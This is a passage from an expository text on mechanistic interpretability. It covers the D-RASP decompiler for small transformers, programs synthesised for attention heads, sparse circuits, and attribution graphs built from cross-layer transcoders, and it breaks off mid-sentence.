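A decompiler for neural networks turns trained weights into a program. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler handled only weights that Tracr had compiled from a program. Huang and colleagues built one for small transformers trained in the ordinary way and presented it at ICML 2026. Their decompiler first translates the network into an exactly equivalent but very long program in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). It then deletes and simplifies lines as long as the program's answers still match the network's.

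### The operations of D-RASP

D-RASP keeps RASP's overall structure but replaces its true-or-false tables with the arithmetic of a real transformer. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At position $i$, `token` is a list of zeros except for a 1 in the slot for the token at that position, and `pos` encodes the position the same way. Every other variable is also a list of numbers at each position, usually with one slot per vocabulary item or one per position.

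| Operation | Result | Counterpart in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | $\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s)$, or $b\, v_k(s)$ if the query plays no part | one term of a head's attention score |
| `aggregate` | $v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} \mathrm{softmax}_s\big(\alpha_1(i,s) + \dots + \alpha_p(i,s)\big)\, w(s)$ | the weighted average that a head computes |
| `element_wise_op` | $v(i) = f\big(v_1(i), \dots, v_m(i)\big)$ | an MLP |
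| `project` | $p(i) = A\, v(i)$, or a constant $b$ | one contribution to the logits |

The prediction is a softmax over the sum of all `project` results. The matrices $A$, the vectors $b$ and the functions $f$ are part of the program. If $A$ is the identity matrix and both inputs are tokens, the score is 1 when the tokens match and 0 otherwise, which D-RASP writes as `k==q`. Shifting the ones by one place and applying the matrix to `pos` gives `k==q-1`, the selector of a previous-token head. Because `aggregate` uses a softmax, a program can also describe a head that attends strongly to one token and weakly to another.

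### Translating the weights exactly

Layer normalisation stands in the way of an exact translation. It subtracts the average from a vector and then divides by the standard deviation, and the division is not linear. The decompiler assumes that a constant can take the place of the division:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta .$$

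Huang and colleagues prove that, if this replacement is exact, every transformer built like GPT-2 has a D-RASP program with the same outputs, and they show how to derive the program from the weights.

The proof uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is $E\,\mathrm{token}(i) + P\,\mathrm{pos}(i)$, where $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices for tokens and positions. A head computes its score by multiplying two such sums, so the score splits into four terms. One of them compares tokens with tokens:

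$$\mathrm{token}(i)^\top \big(E^\top W_Q^\top W_K E\big)\, \mathrm{token}(s).$$

The other three compare tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. Each term becomes a `select` line with the bracketed product as its matrix $A$. A person can read this matrix because its rows and columns stand for vocabulary items, unlike those of $W_Q$, which have no particular meaning.

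The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of the tokens it attends to and an average of their positions. If a head in the second layer reads one of these averages, the result becomes a separate variable. Each variable therefore corresponds to one path that information can take through the attention heads. An MLP starts a new path because it is nonlinear. With the right coefficients, the variables add up to the residual stream at every layer, so at this stage the program reproduces the network's internal values as well as its outputs.

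The drawback is that the translation can be very long. For a network with one layer and four heads, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, it has 56 lines. Each head takes four `select` lines and two `aggregate` lines, and the MLP takes ten lines once the decompiler has split it by input. The rest are 20 `project` lines, a bias and the prediction. With four layers of four heads, the number of variables grows tenfold at every layer and the number of selectors grows with the square of the number of variables, so the translation has 16,201,616 lines.

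### Pruning and simplifying

The decompiler gives each connection in the network a gate and prunes the network without ever writing out the long version of the program. It trains all the gates together to minimise both the difference between the original and pruned networks' output probabilities and the number of connections left open. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the signal. The constant is the same at every position in the text, so it cannot carry information about the input. During the same training, the decompiler also fits the constants that replace layer normalisation.

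The decompiler starts by pruning connections between whole components, each of which corresponds to many lines of the program. It then separates the remaining connections into individual paths, and after that into individual query-key pairs. It also tries to replace an MLP that has several inputs with a sum of single-input MLPs.

Huang and colleagues judge a program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network at every position that counts. They repeat the pruning with stronger and weaker pressure towards short programs, and choose the shortest program that matches on at least 90% of inputs. The 56 lines and the 16,201,616 lines both shrink to the same three lines, which average the tokens seen so far to get each character's share, use the shares as logits, and take the softmax. The most frequent character therefore gets the highest probability.

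The remaining program is short, but its matrices can still be large tables of numbers. The decompiler tries to replace each table with a pattern from a library, such as `k==q`, "attend to the beginning-of-sequence token" or "prefer later positions". For functions that come from MLPs, the library includes one function that copies the input unchanged and another that keeps only its largest entry. If no pattern fits a matrix, the decompiler pushes the matrix's entries towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read.

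In the published programs, library patterns account for 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP functions, so for most operations a person still has to interpret a heat map or a list of sample inputs and outputs. Replacing operations with library patterns can also reduce accuracy after the program has passed the 90% test. It lowered one program's match from 92% to 80% and another's from 94% to 86%, although the average over all programs stayed at 95%.

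### Induction, recovered automatically

One of the networks had two layers with one head each and learned to copy a list in which no token repeats. Leaving out its separate rules for special tokens, the extracted program is:

```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2         = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
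logits2    = project(op=bias)
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the network has read the list 14, 23, 6 and a separator, and has copied the first two numbers.

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| `a1` | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | separator | 14 |

The token at the last position is 23. The only position where `a1` is 23 holds the token 6, so `a2` becomes 6 and the network copies 6 next. A rule for special tokens makes the separator retrieve the first item, and the bias ends the sequence when `a2` holds no ordinary token.

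This is the induction circuit from the earlier sections, with `a1` as the output of the previous-token head, but here it was recovered without anyone having to guess it first. The program matches the network on 94% of inputs. It covers lists of any length up to 150 in a few lines, whereas a circuit drawn for one prompt would need a separate connection to every position where the matching token might appear.

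Other programs were less expected. A one-layer network that sorts numbers attends to those slightly larger than the current one, and an MLP then picks the strongest candidate. A network that copies lists with repeated tokens but no repeated pairs at first used two separate selectors to match the current and previous tokens. By the end of training, it had replaced them with a single MLP that encodes three tokens jointly, although its accuracy had hardly changed since the earlier version.

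### Length generalisation and what decompiles

Huang and colleagues wanted to test the length-generalisation conjecture, which Zhou and colleagues proposed along with RASP-L. According to this conjecture, a transformer will generalise in length, staying accurate on inputs longer than any it saw in training, if the task has a short RASP program. The reasoning is that a program is the same for every length, while shortcuts for short inputs may not work on long ones. Earlier support came from comparisons between tasks, which showed that networks tended to generalise where a short program existed. These comparisons did not show whether the networks had learned those programs.

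The theory concerns C-RASP, but D-RASP expresses exactly the same functions if its programs avoid `pos`, round their intermediate results to a fixed number of bits, and use only matrix entries that are minus infinity or the logarithm of a positive fraction. The softmax exponentiates these entries, which gives zero or a fraction. Every attention average is then a ratio of weighted counts, and C-RASP can find its rounded value by comparing counts. Conversely, an evenly weighted average has the same sign as the corresponding sum of counts, so D-RASP can make any comparison that C-RASP makes. The theorem does not cover the copying program because it uses `pos`, but the program does so only to find a neighbouring position, which some extensions of C-RASP allow.

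Huang and colleagues trained transformers with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. Training inputs had lengths of up to 50, and test inputs up to 150. For each task they kept the network that generalised best, and for some they added others for comparison. The program had to match the network over the whole range of lengths.

| | Tasks where the best network generalised | Tasks where it did not |
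|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with many repetitions. Networks that generalised often yielded similar programs across different random seeds. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent character had seven different sets of surviving connections, but all yielded the same program.

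### Could a failure count against the method?

Huang and colleagues treat the failures as a finding about the networks. They think a network that breaks down on longer inputs probably relies on heuristics for which no short D-RASP program exists, so a decompiler should fail to find one. They also accept that the method can miss a program that does exist, if the linear replacement for layer normalisation fails or an MLP cannot be split.

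One or the other of these two explanations can account for any single failure. The decompiler succeeded on networks that recognise brackets nested at most two, four and twelve deep, but failed on the one for depth three. A short program for depth three surely exists, since the program for depth four needs only a different threshold. The obstacle was layer normalisation. Another network had to recognise strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0, a task that C-RASP cannot express. It scored 100% at every length tested, but the decompiler failed on it too. Huang and colleagues suggest that the test strings were too easy to expose the network's weakness. They may well be right, but then a network that passes the test and cannot be decompiled can still be counted as one that never really generalised.

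The association between decompilation and generalisation across networks is an empirical result. Among about 30 networks and training checkpoints on the algorithmic tasks, the ones that were successfully decompiled were exactly those that generalised, reaching 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. The match was slightly less exact when networks were retrained with new seeds. All ten networks trained to copy lists without repeated pairs generalised, but only seven were successfully decompiled. On another task, two of the ten networks were successfully decompiled although none generalised.

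The most informative check used six networks that were almost perfect on training lengths and poor on longer inputs. When Huang and colleagues required the programs to match the networks only up to length 50, three of the six became decompilable. These three had failed earlier because the programs had to imitate the networks' erratic answers on long inputs, so that failure is little evidence of how the networks solve short ones. For the other three, the match still fell to nearly zero once layer normalisation was made linear. Networks that need the original layer normalisation mostly stayed dense under pruning even when they were allowed to keep it, which suggests that tangled computation is part of the reason they resist decompilation. Measuring how often the decompiler misses a program would require running it on networks known to contain one.

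This work covers networks trained on one task each, with GPT-2's position encoding. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. They think it might still contain such programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* also warns against expecting a trained transformer to decompile cleanly into one symbolic program.

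### Python programs for attention heads

Programs are easier to recover from language models one component at a time. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a separate language model write a Python function for every attention head in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. Each function takes a sentence and returns a table of predicted attention weights.

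They began by recording a head's attention on simple children's stories. A prompt of about 4,000 tokens then listed the strongest links between tokens. For one first-layer head in GPT-2, for instance, the list showed nearly every word attending to itself with a weight close to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a function to reproduce the pattern, with access to standard tools for parsing English, and revised it once after seeing its best and worst predictions. The score is the overlap between the real table $A$ and the predicted table $\hat{A}$, known as intersection over union:

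$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{t,s} \min(A_{t,s}, \hat{A}_{t,s})}{\sum_{t,s} \max(A_{t,s}, \hat{A}_{t,s})}.$$

If a token spreads its attention over three others as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all the attention on the first, the score for that row is $0.7/1.3$, or about 0.54. The measure is fairly strict, since a score of 0.69 means the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place.

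The final library held 1,664 programs, one per head, and cost about $150 to generate. Hayes and colleagues then searched each model's whole library for the best program for each head, and reported average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. Their appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The fit was much worse for BERT, whose heads can attend in both directions.

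Much of the fit between programs and heads came from searching the library. In TinyLlama, the program written for a head scored only 28% on average, and for 99.9% of heads a program written for another head scored higher. The language model thus seldom identified what a particular TinyLlama head does. It produced a stock of common attention patterns, many of them variants of "attend to the first token", from which a search could pick the nearest.

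Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs capture what the heads contribute by running them inside the models. Each program's output replaced its head's attention weights, while the head's OV circuit still determined what was copied. They replaced the best-fitting heads first. With 25% of heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% before 10% of heads had been replaced.

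That comparison makes the programs look better than they should, because a wrong attention pattern feeds misleading information into the rest of the network. Deleting the head is a fairer comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On question-answering benchmarks, programs and deletion gave nearly the same results until about half the heads were affected in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama.

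Hayes and colleagues conclude that many of the first heads replaced are attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token and contribute almost nothing. A program for such a head is accurate and easy to write, but if the model still performs well after the replacement, that doesn't show that the program captures a useful computation. Their claim that programs can replace 30–40% of heads without hurting benchmark performance is therefore weaker than it sounds. The better evidence is that in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, perplexity is lower when heads are replaced with programs than when they are deleted, so the programs preserve some of what the heads do.

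Even a perfect program of this kind would predict where a head attends without explaining why. The head computes its scores from the residual stream, which earlier layers have written to, while the program computes them from the sentence, sometimes using a grammar parser that has no counterpart in the network. Like the backward scan for induction, a program that reads only the text cannot predict the effect of swapping a previous-token head's marks. Because each program reads only the text, none takes another's output as input, so the 1,664 programs do not combine into a larger one.

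### Code from recurrent and sparse networks

Extraction into Python began with simpler networks. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Michaud and colleagues' method MIPS, from *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), converts such networks into finite state machines and then into Python by symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. For example, the hidden states of a network that tracks whether it has seen an odd number of 1s may fall into two clusters. One can then number the clusters 0 and 1, tabulate how each input moves the network between them, and find that `state = (state + input) % 2` fits the table. Hayes and colleagues note that MIPS left transformers and larger networks as an open problem.

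Symbolic regression has become easier to apply with *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), a library that wraps a component of a network, records its inputs and outputs, and fits a readable equation to them. An equation is only as clear as its variables, so the method works well where the inputs are physical quantities. It works less well inside a language model, where a component takes hundreds of numbers as input and these seldom mean anything individually.

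Gao and colleagues at OpenAI addressed the cause of that difficulty in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then pruned the models further to isolate the part that performs each of several hand-made tasks. Each node in such a circuit is a single row or column of a weight matrix, and each edge is a single nonzero weight, so the circuit is much more detailed than a list of attention heads.

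One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, the first MLP writes two variables into the residual stream. One detects a quotation mark, and the other records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first variable as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. This description is already nearly a program, because each variable has one meaning and a known location in the network.

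Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed size, setting more of a model's weights to zero makes it easier to interpret but less capable, though larger models achieve a better balance of the two. They doubt anyone will build frontier models this way because sparse models are so expensive to train. They hope instead for a fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps on the level of GPT-3.

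It may also be possible to recover programs from dense models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes how to rewrite an existing model's weight matrices as units that each read from and write to only a few places. On GPT-2 and models up to Qwen3.5-27B, this gave smaller circuits than training sparse replacements did, at the same fidelity.

Pruning can also mislead, because a search over subsets of connections can assemble a working circuit that the network never used as such. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that similar masking methods performed well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. The post presents evidence that the problem also occurs in weight-sparse transformers, and argues that researchers should not aim only for small circuits that perform well.

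The same doubt applies to attempts to turn these circuits into code. *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), a small project announced on the forum Hacker News, starts from a pruned circuit, such as the one for closing quotes or one that tracks bracket depth. It trains a tiny ReLU network to match the circuit on every input in a bounded set. It aims to produce a short Python program and a formal proof that the program and circuit are equivalent on that set. Such a proof would be a much stronger guarantee than 90% agreement on random samples, but it would cover only the pruned circuit, so if the circuit misrepresents the model, the program will misrepresent it in the same way.

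Proofs also require a program language small enough for a solver to handle. The language in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) covers little beyond simple rules about position and token identity. The paper proposes adding operations for scanning, matching and keeping a stack of limited depth. It also proposes using inputs that refute a program to find missing conditions or variables to add to the language. For behaviours spread thinly over many components, it suggests fine-tuning the model to move the behaviour into a module reserved for it, though the program would then describe the altered model rather than the original.

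### Equations for what a vector contains

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, recover equations for a network's internal vectors and leave its operations aside. Their starting point is that a vector for "cats chase dogs" cannot simply be the sum of three word vectors, or "dogs chase cats" would have the same one. They propose that networks pair each element, or filler, with a role such as subject or verb:

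$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b .$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for the filler and $r_i$ is a vector for its role. The tensor product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other and puts the results in a table. $W$ and $b$ map the sum of these tables into the network's coordinates.

Their method, DISCOVER, begins with a researcher's guess about the roles. It fits the vectors, $W$ and $b$ so that the equation matches the network's internal vectors as closely as possible. It then feeds the vectors the equation produces to the rest of the network and counts how often the final answer is still correct.

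In ten recurrent networks trained to reverse a list of letters, the equation worked on at least 99.98% of test lists when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. The fit was poor when the role was the position counted from the left alone, and worse when all letters shared a single role. A good fit is therefore informative, because wrong guesses about the roles do fail. But it does not show which roles the network uses, because a guess can fit well while including more detail than necessary. For example, positions counted from both ends can reproduce the fit of positions counted from one end.

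McCoy and colleagues then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python functions and three ways of rewriting sentences. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the input tokens that varied between examples with vectors computed from the equation. Accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. For the equation to work, each token's vector also had to represent the preceding tokens, with roles specific to the task.

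The vectors can also be edited term by term. Given $-2 + 3 \times -4$, subtracting the term for 3 and adding one for 8 changed the model's answer from −14 to −34. This kind of edit succeeded 97.8% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject also worked, but only when the vectors of other tokens were edited as well, because information about structure is spread more widely across tokens than information about which word is present.

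McCoy and colleagues also tested whether a network combines fillers with roles systematically or stores every pair separately. They hid some pairs, such as the letter C in third place, while fitting the equation, and then tried it on lists that contained them. If a list has $n$ hidden pairs and the network stores them separately, one can only guess which of the $n$ letters goes in which of the $n$ places, with a $1/n!$ chance of being right. The equation did clearly better than that for nearly all the letter networks when several pairs were hidden. This is evidence of a composable code, in which the descriptions of "C" and "third place" together determine the description of "C in third place".

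The equation describes the structure of the vectors, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the network computes them by taking tensor products. For GPT-OSS, the roles come from parsing rules that the researchers wrote for each task. One role in the Python task is "second letter in the list that is the value of the variable x". The parser can assign this role only after connecting the variable with its value, so the equation includes the result of that step but does not describe how the network carries it out.

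## Attribution graphs as records of single computations

An attribution graph describes how a language model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, and its edges give the size of each feature's direct effect on later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the current method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, and applies it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. An attribution graph covers a single run, whereas a program recovered from a small network covers every input to its task, but researchers can draw a graph for almost any prompt and for much larger models.

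### Cross-layer transcoders

The method begins by replacing the MLPs with something easier to read. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to imitate an MLP through features that people can label. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

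$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds the direction that each feature reads, and the decoders $W_{\text{dec}}$ hold the directions that it writes at each layer. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimises

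$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

The first term penalises errors in the imitation. The second is a sparsity penalty, in which $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert$ is the norm of feature $i$'s concatenated decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

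The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Attribution graphs are shorter when features can write to multiple layers. Networks often amplify the same information in one layer after another, and per-layer transcoders represent each amplification with a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with features in layer 1.

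### Building the graph

A replacement model is the original model with every MLP swapped for its imitation. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement matched the original's top prediction on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy cases. Barez and colleagues still cite about 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a 2026 paper, reports 98.7% agreement for a small Qwen-3 model, but that figure is not comparable with the 50% because it was measured on prompts from the paper's own tasks.

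An error rate of one in two is too high for explaining individual predictions, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt, producing a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the divisors in its normalisation steps and the transcoder's error at every layer and position. They insert these values into the replacement model as constants. On that prompt, the corrected model matches the original's activations and outputs exactly. The inserted values guarantee this match, so it does not show that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

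The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. Freezing attention and normalisation makes every direct effect between two features linear. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} .$$

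Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a vector written at layer $\ell$ reaches the target's layer and position, directly through the residual stream or through the OV parts of the frozen heads. The virtual weight is large if the vector that arrives points in the direction the target reads.

A feature's input before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a model is completing "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and a basketball feature with a threshold of 1.2 has these inputs (the numbers are invented):

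| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "sport" feature | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "football" feature | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Embedding of "of" | | | 0.1 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |
| **Sum** | | | **3.0** |

The sum exceeds the threshold, so the feature's activation is 3.0. Without the "Michael Jordan" feature, the sum would be 1.0 and the basketball feature would be inactive. The error node has no incoming edges, so a reader can't trace its 0.4 further back.

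### How much of the computation the features carry

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. Both begin by taking the absolute value of every edge and dividing by the total entering each node. In the example the absolute values add up to 3.8, so the "Michael Jordan" feature supplies 53% of the basketball feature's input and the error node 11%. If $\hat A$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another through paths of any length is an entry of

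$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I .$$

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the scores for a target logit $t$ as

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}} .$$

The first sum runs over the token embeddings $e$ and gives the share of influence on the logit that starts from the prompt rather than from an error node. In the second, $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s direct input that does not come from error nodes, and the logit itself has weight one.

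Suppose a chain runs from a token through two features to the logit, and each of the last three nodes gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, but replacement is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, because the 80% shares multiply along the path. Per-layer transcoders have longer paths, so errors lower their replacement scores more. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness of 0.80 and replacement of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder, against 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer ones.

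Zhuo and colleagues report more recent scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over 100 prompts. Their transcoder ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the 360 strongest for each token. It scored 0.617 on replacement and 0.902 on completeness, compared with 0.589 and 0.897 for a JumpReLU transcoder that used 452 features per token. Even with the better transcoder, more than a third of the influence on an average prediction came from nodes that nobody can interpret, and 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs remained unexplained.

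Completeness can stay high when a transcoder no longer fits its model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes editing a single fact in a model's weights while keeping the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but median completeness fell by only about 0.06 because error nodes accounted for what the features could no longer reconstruct.

### Pruning and grouping

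The attribution graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of that influence. They then remove weak edges in a similar way. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

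Researchers then group features that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three of its active features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but they matter here only because the word starts with "D", so they form one supernode. The simplified graph runs from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying each initial in the right place, and then to a "say DAG" feature.

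Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried covered all their cases. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate that an experienced person needs two hours to read one graph. Their method runs each feature on a few related prompts and sorts it by fixed rules. For example, a feature that always peaks on "Texas" becomes part of a "Texas" supernode, and one that peaks just before "Austin" becomes part of a "say Austin" supernode.

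For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes and scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A human-labelled version had 21 features in five supernodes and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. The automatic version scored higher at least partly because it included many more features.

Interventions are a better test of the labels. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for Texas, trying several combinations of supernodes. The model's answer changed to Austin for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features. In other domains, the success rate ranged from 78% for book authors to 19% for painters' first names.

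### What the graphs can show

Attribution graphs can reveal intermediate steps that a reader would not guess from the output. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit, others estimate the size of the sum, and their results combine to give 95. "Lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, lie between the features for the inputs and those for the sum.

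These intermediate features are necessary because a single feature can only add its inputs and apply a threshold. Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair of numbers with a sum of 5, and let $f(x,y)$ be its input before the threshold. Since $f$ adds a contribution from each number,

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make the left side positive, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must too, so the feature would respond to a wrong sum.

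When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the path for the last digit collapsed and the path for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they reversed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected if it had added 6 to 6.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the open-source library circuit-tracer to study Qwen-3 models with per-layer transcoders. The 14-billion-parameter model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The graph for this output contains features for "accountant", which the model has not yet written, and these activate features that determine the article. Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features,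 so much of it passes through the intermediate steps in the graph.

### Attention without reasons

An attribution graph records where attention heads attended but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of induction in which Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" output, which shows what the model copied. No edge shows that the model chose that token because "Aunt" came before it.

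Compared with the earlier induction programs, the graph keeps the final copying step but replaces the rule that selects a position with a table of recorded numbers. It therefore fails the test of swapping the marks in "k r m k". The marks affect the output only through the induction head's choice of position, and the graph freezes that choice, so it still predicts "r" when the idealised network switches to "m".

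Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention scores. Before the softmax, a head's score is a product of the residual streams at the querying position $q$ and the attended position $k$. If each stream is a sum of feature vectors $v$ with activations $a$, plus a remainder $r$ for bias and error, the score splits into pairs:

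$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)} a_j^{(k)}\, \big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms containing } r .$$

Each term shows how much one feature at the querying position and one at the attended position raise or lower the attention between them.

The extension also has to identify which heads carry each edge. Between transcoder features many layers apart, the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream itself from sparse features, at every layer. An edge then crosses only one layer of attention, and head $h$ contributes

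$$a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\,\text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

to the edge from feature $s$ at position $p_s$ to feature $t$ at position $p_t$, where $O_hV_h$ is the head's OV matrix. In exchange, steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only very close to the prompt under study.

The extended graph recovers both steps of the "Aunt Sally" circuit. One group of heads copies "Aunt" onto the token "Sally", where it becomes a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the attention scores of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. The rule of matching identical tokens doesn't capture this version of induction, which selects tokens partly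 by meaning.

In another example, the original graphs could not distinguish two opposite answers. Haiku outputs "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the important edges come from similar features on the word "banana", but different attention heads carry them. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does when it doesn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the attention scores of these heads was enough to turn the answer from yes to no.

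The extension still explains attention scores rather than the attention weights computed from them. The softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position, so a head may attend to one token because the others scored low, and finding those cases takes manual inspection. Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of position, which should matter if a text mentions several aunts.

### From one prompt to all prompts

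Every edge in an attribution graph includes quantities recorded on one run: activations, attention patterns, normalisation divisors and errors. Changing a word of the prompt can change all of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also looked for global weights, which would describe the connections between features on every prompt. The part of an edge that goes directly through the residual stream has such a weight,

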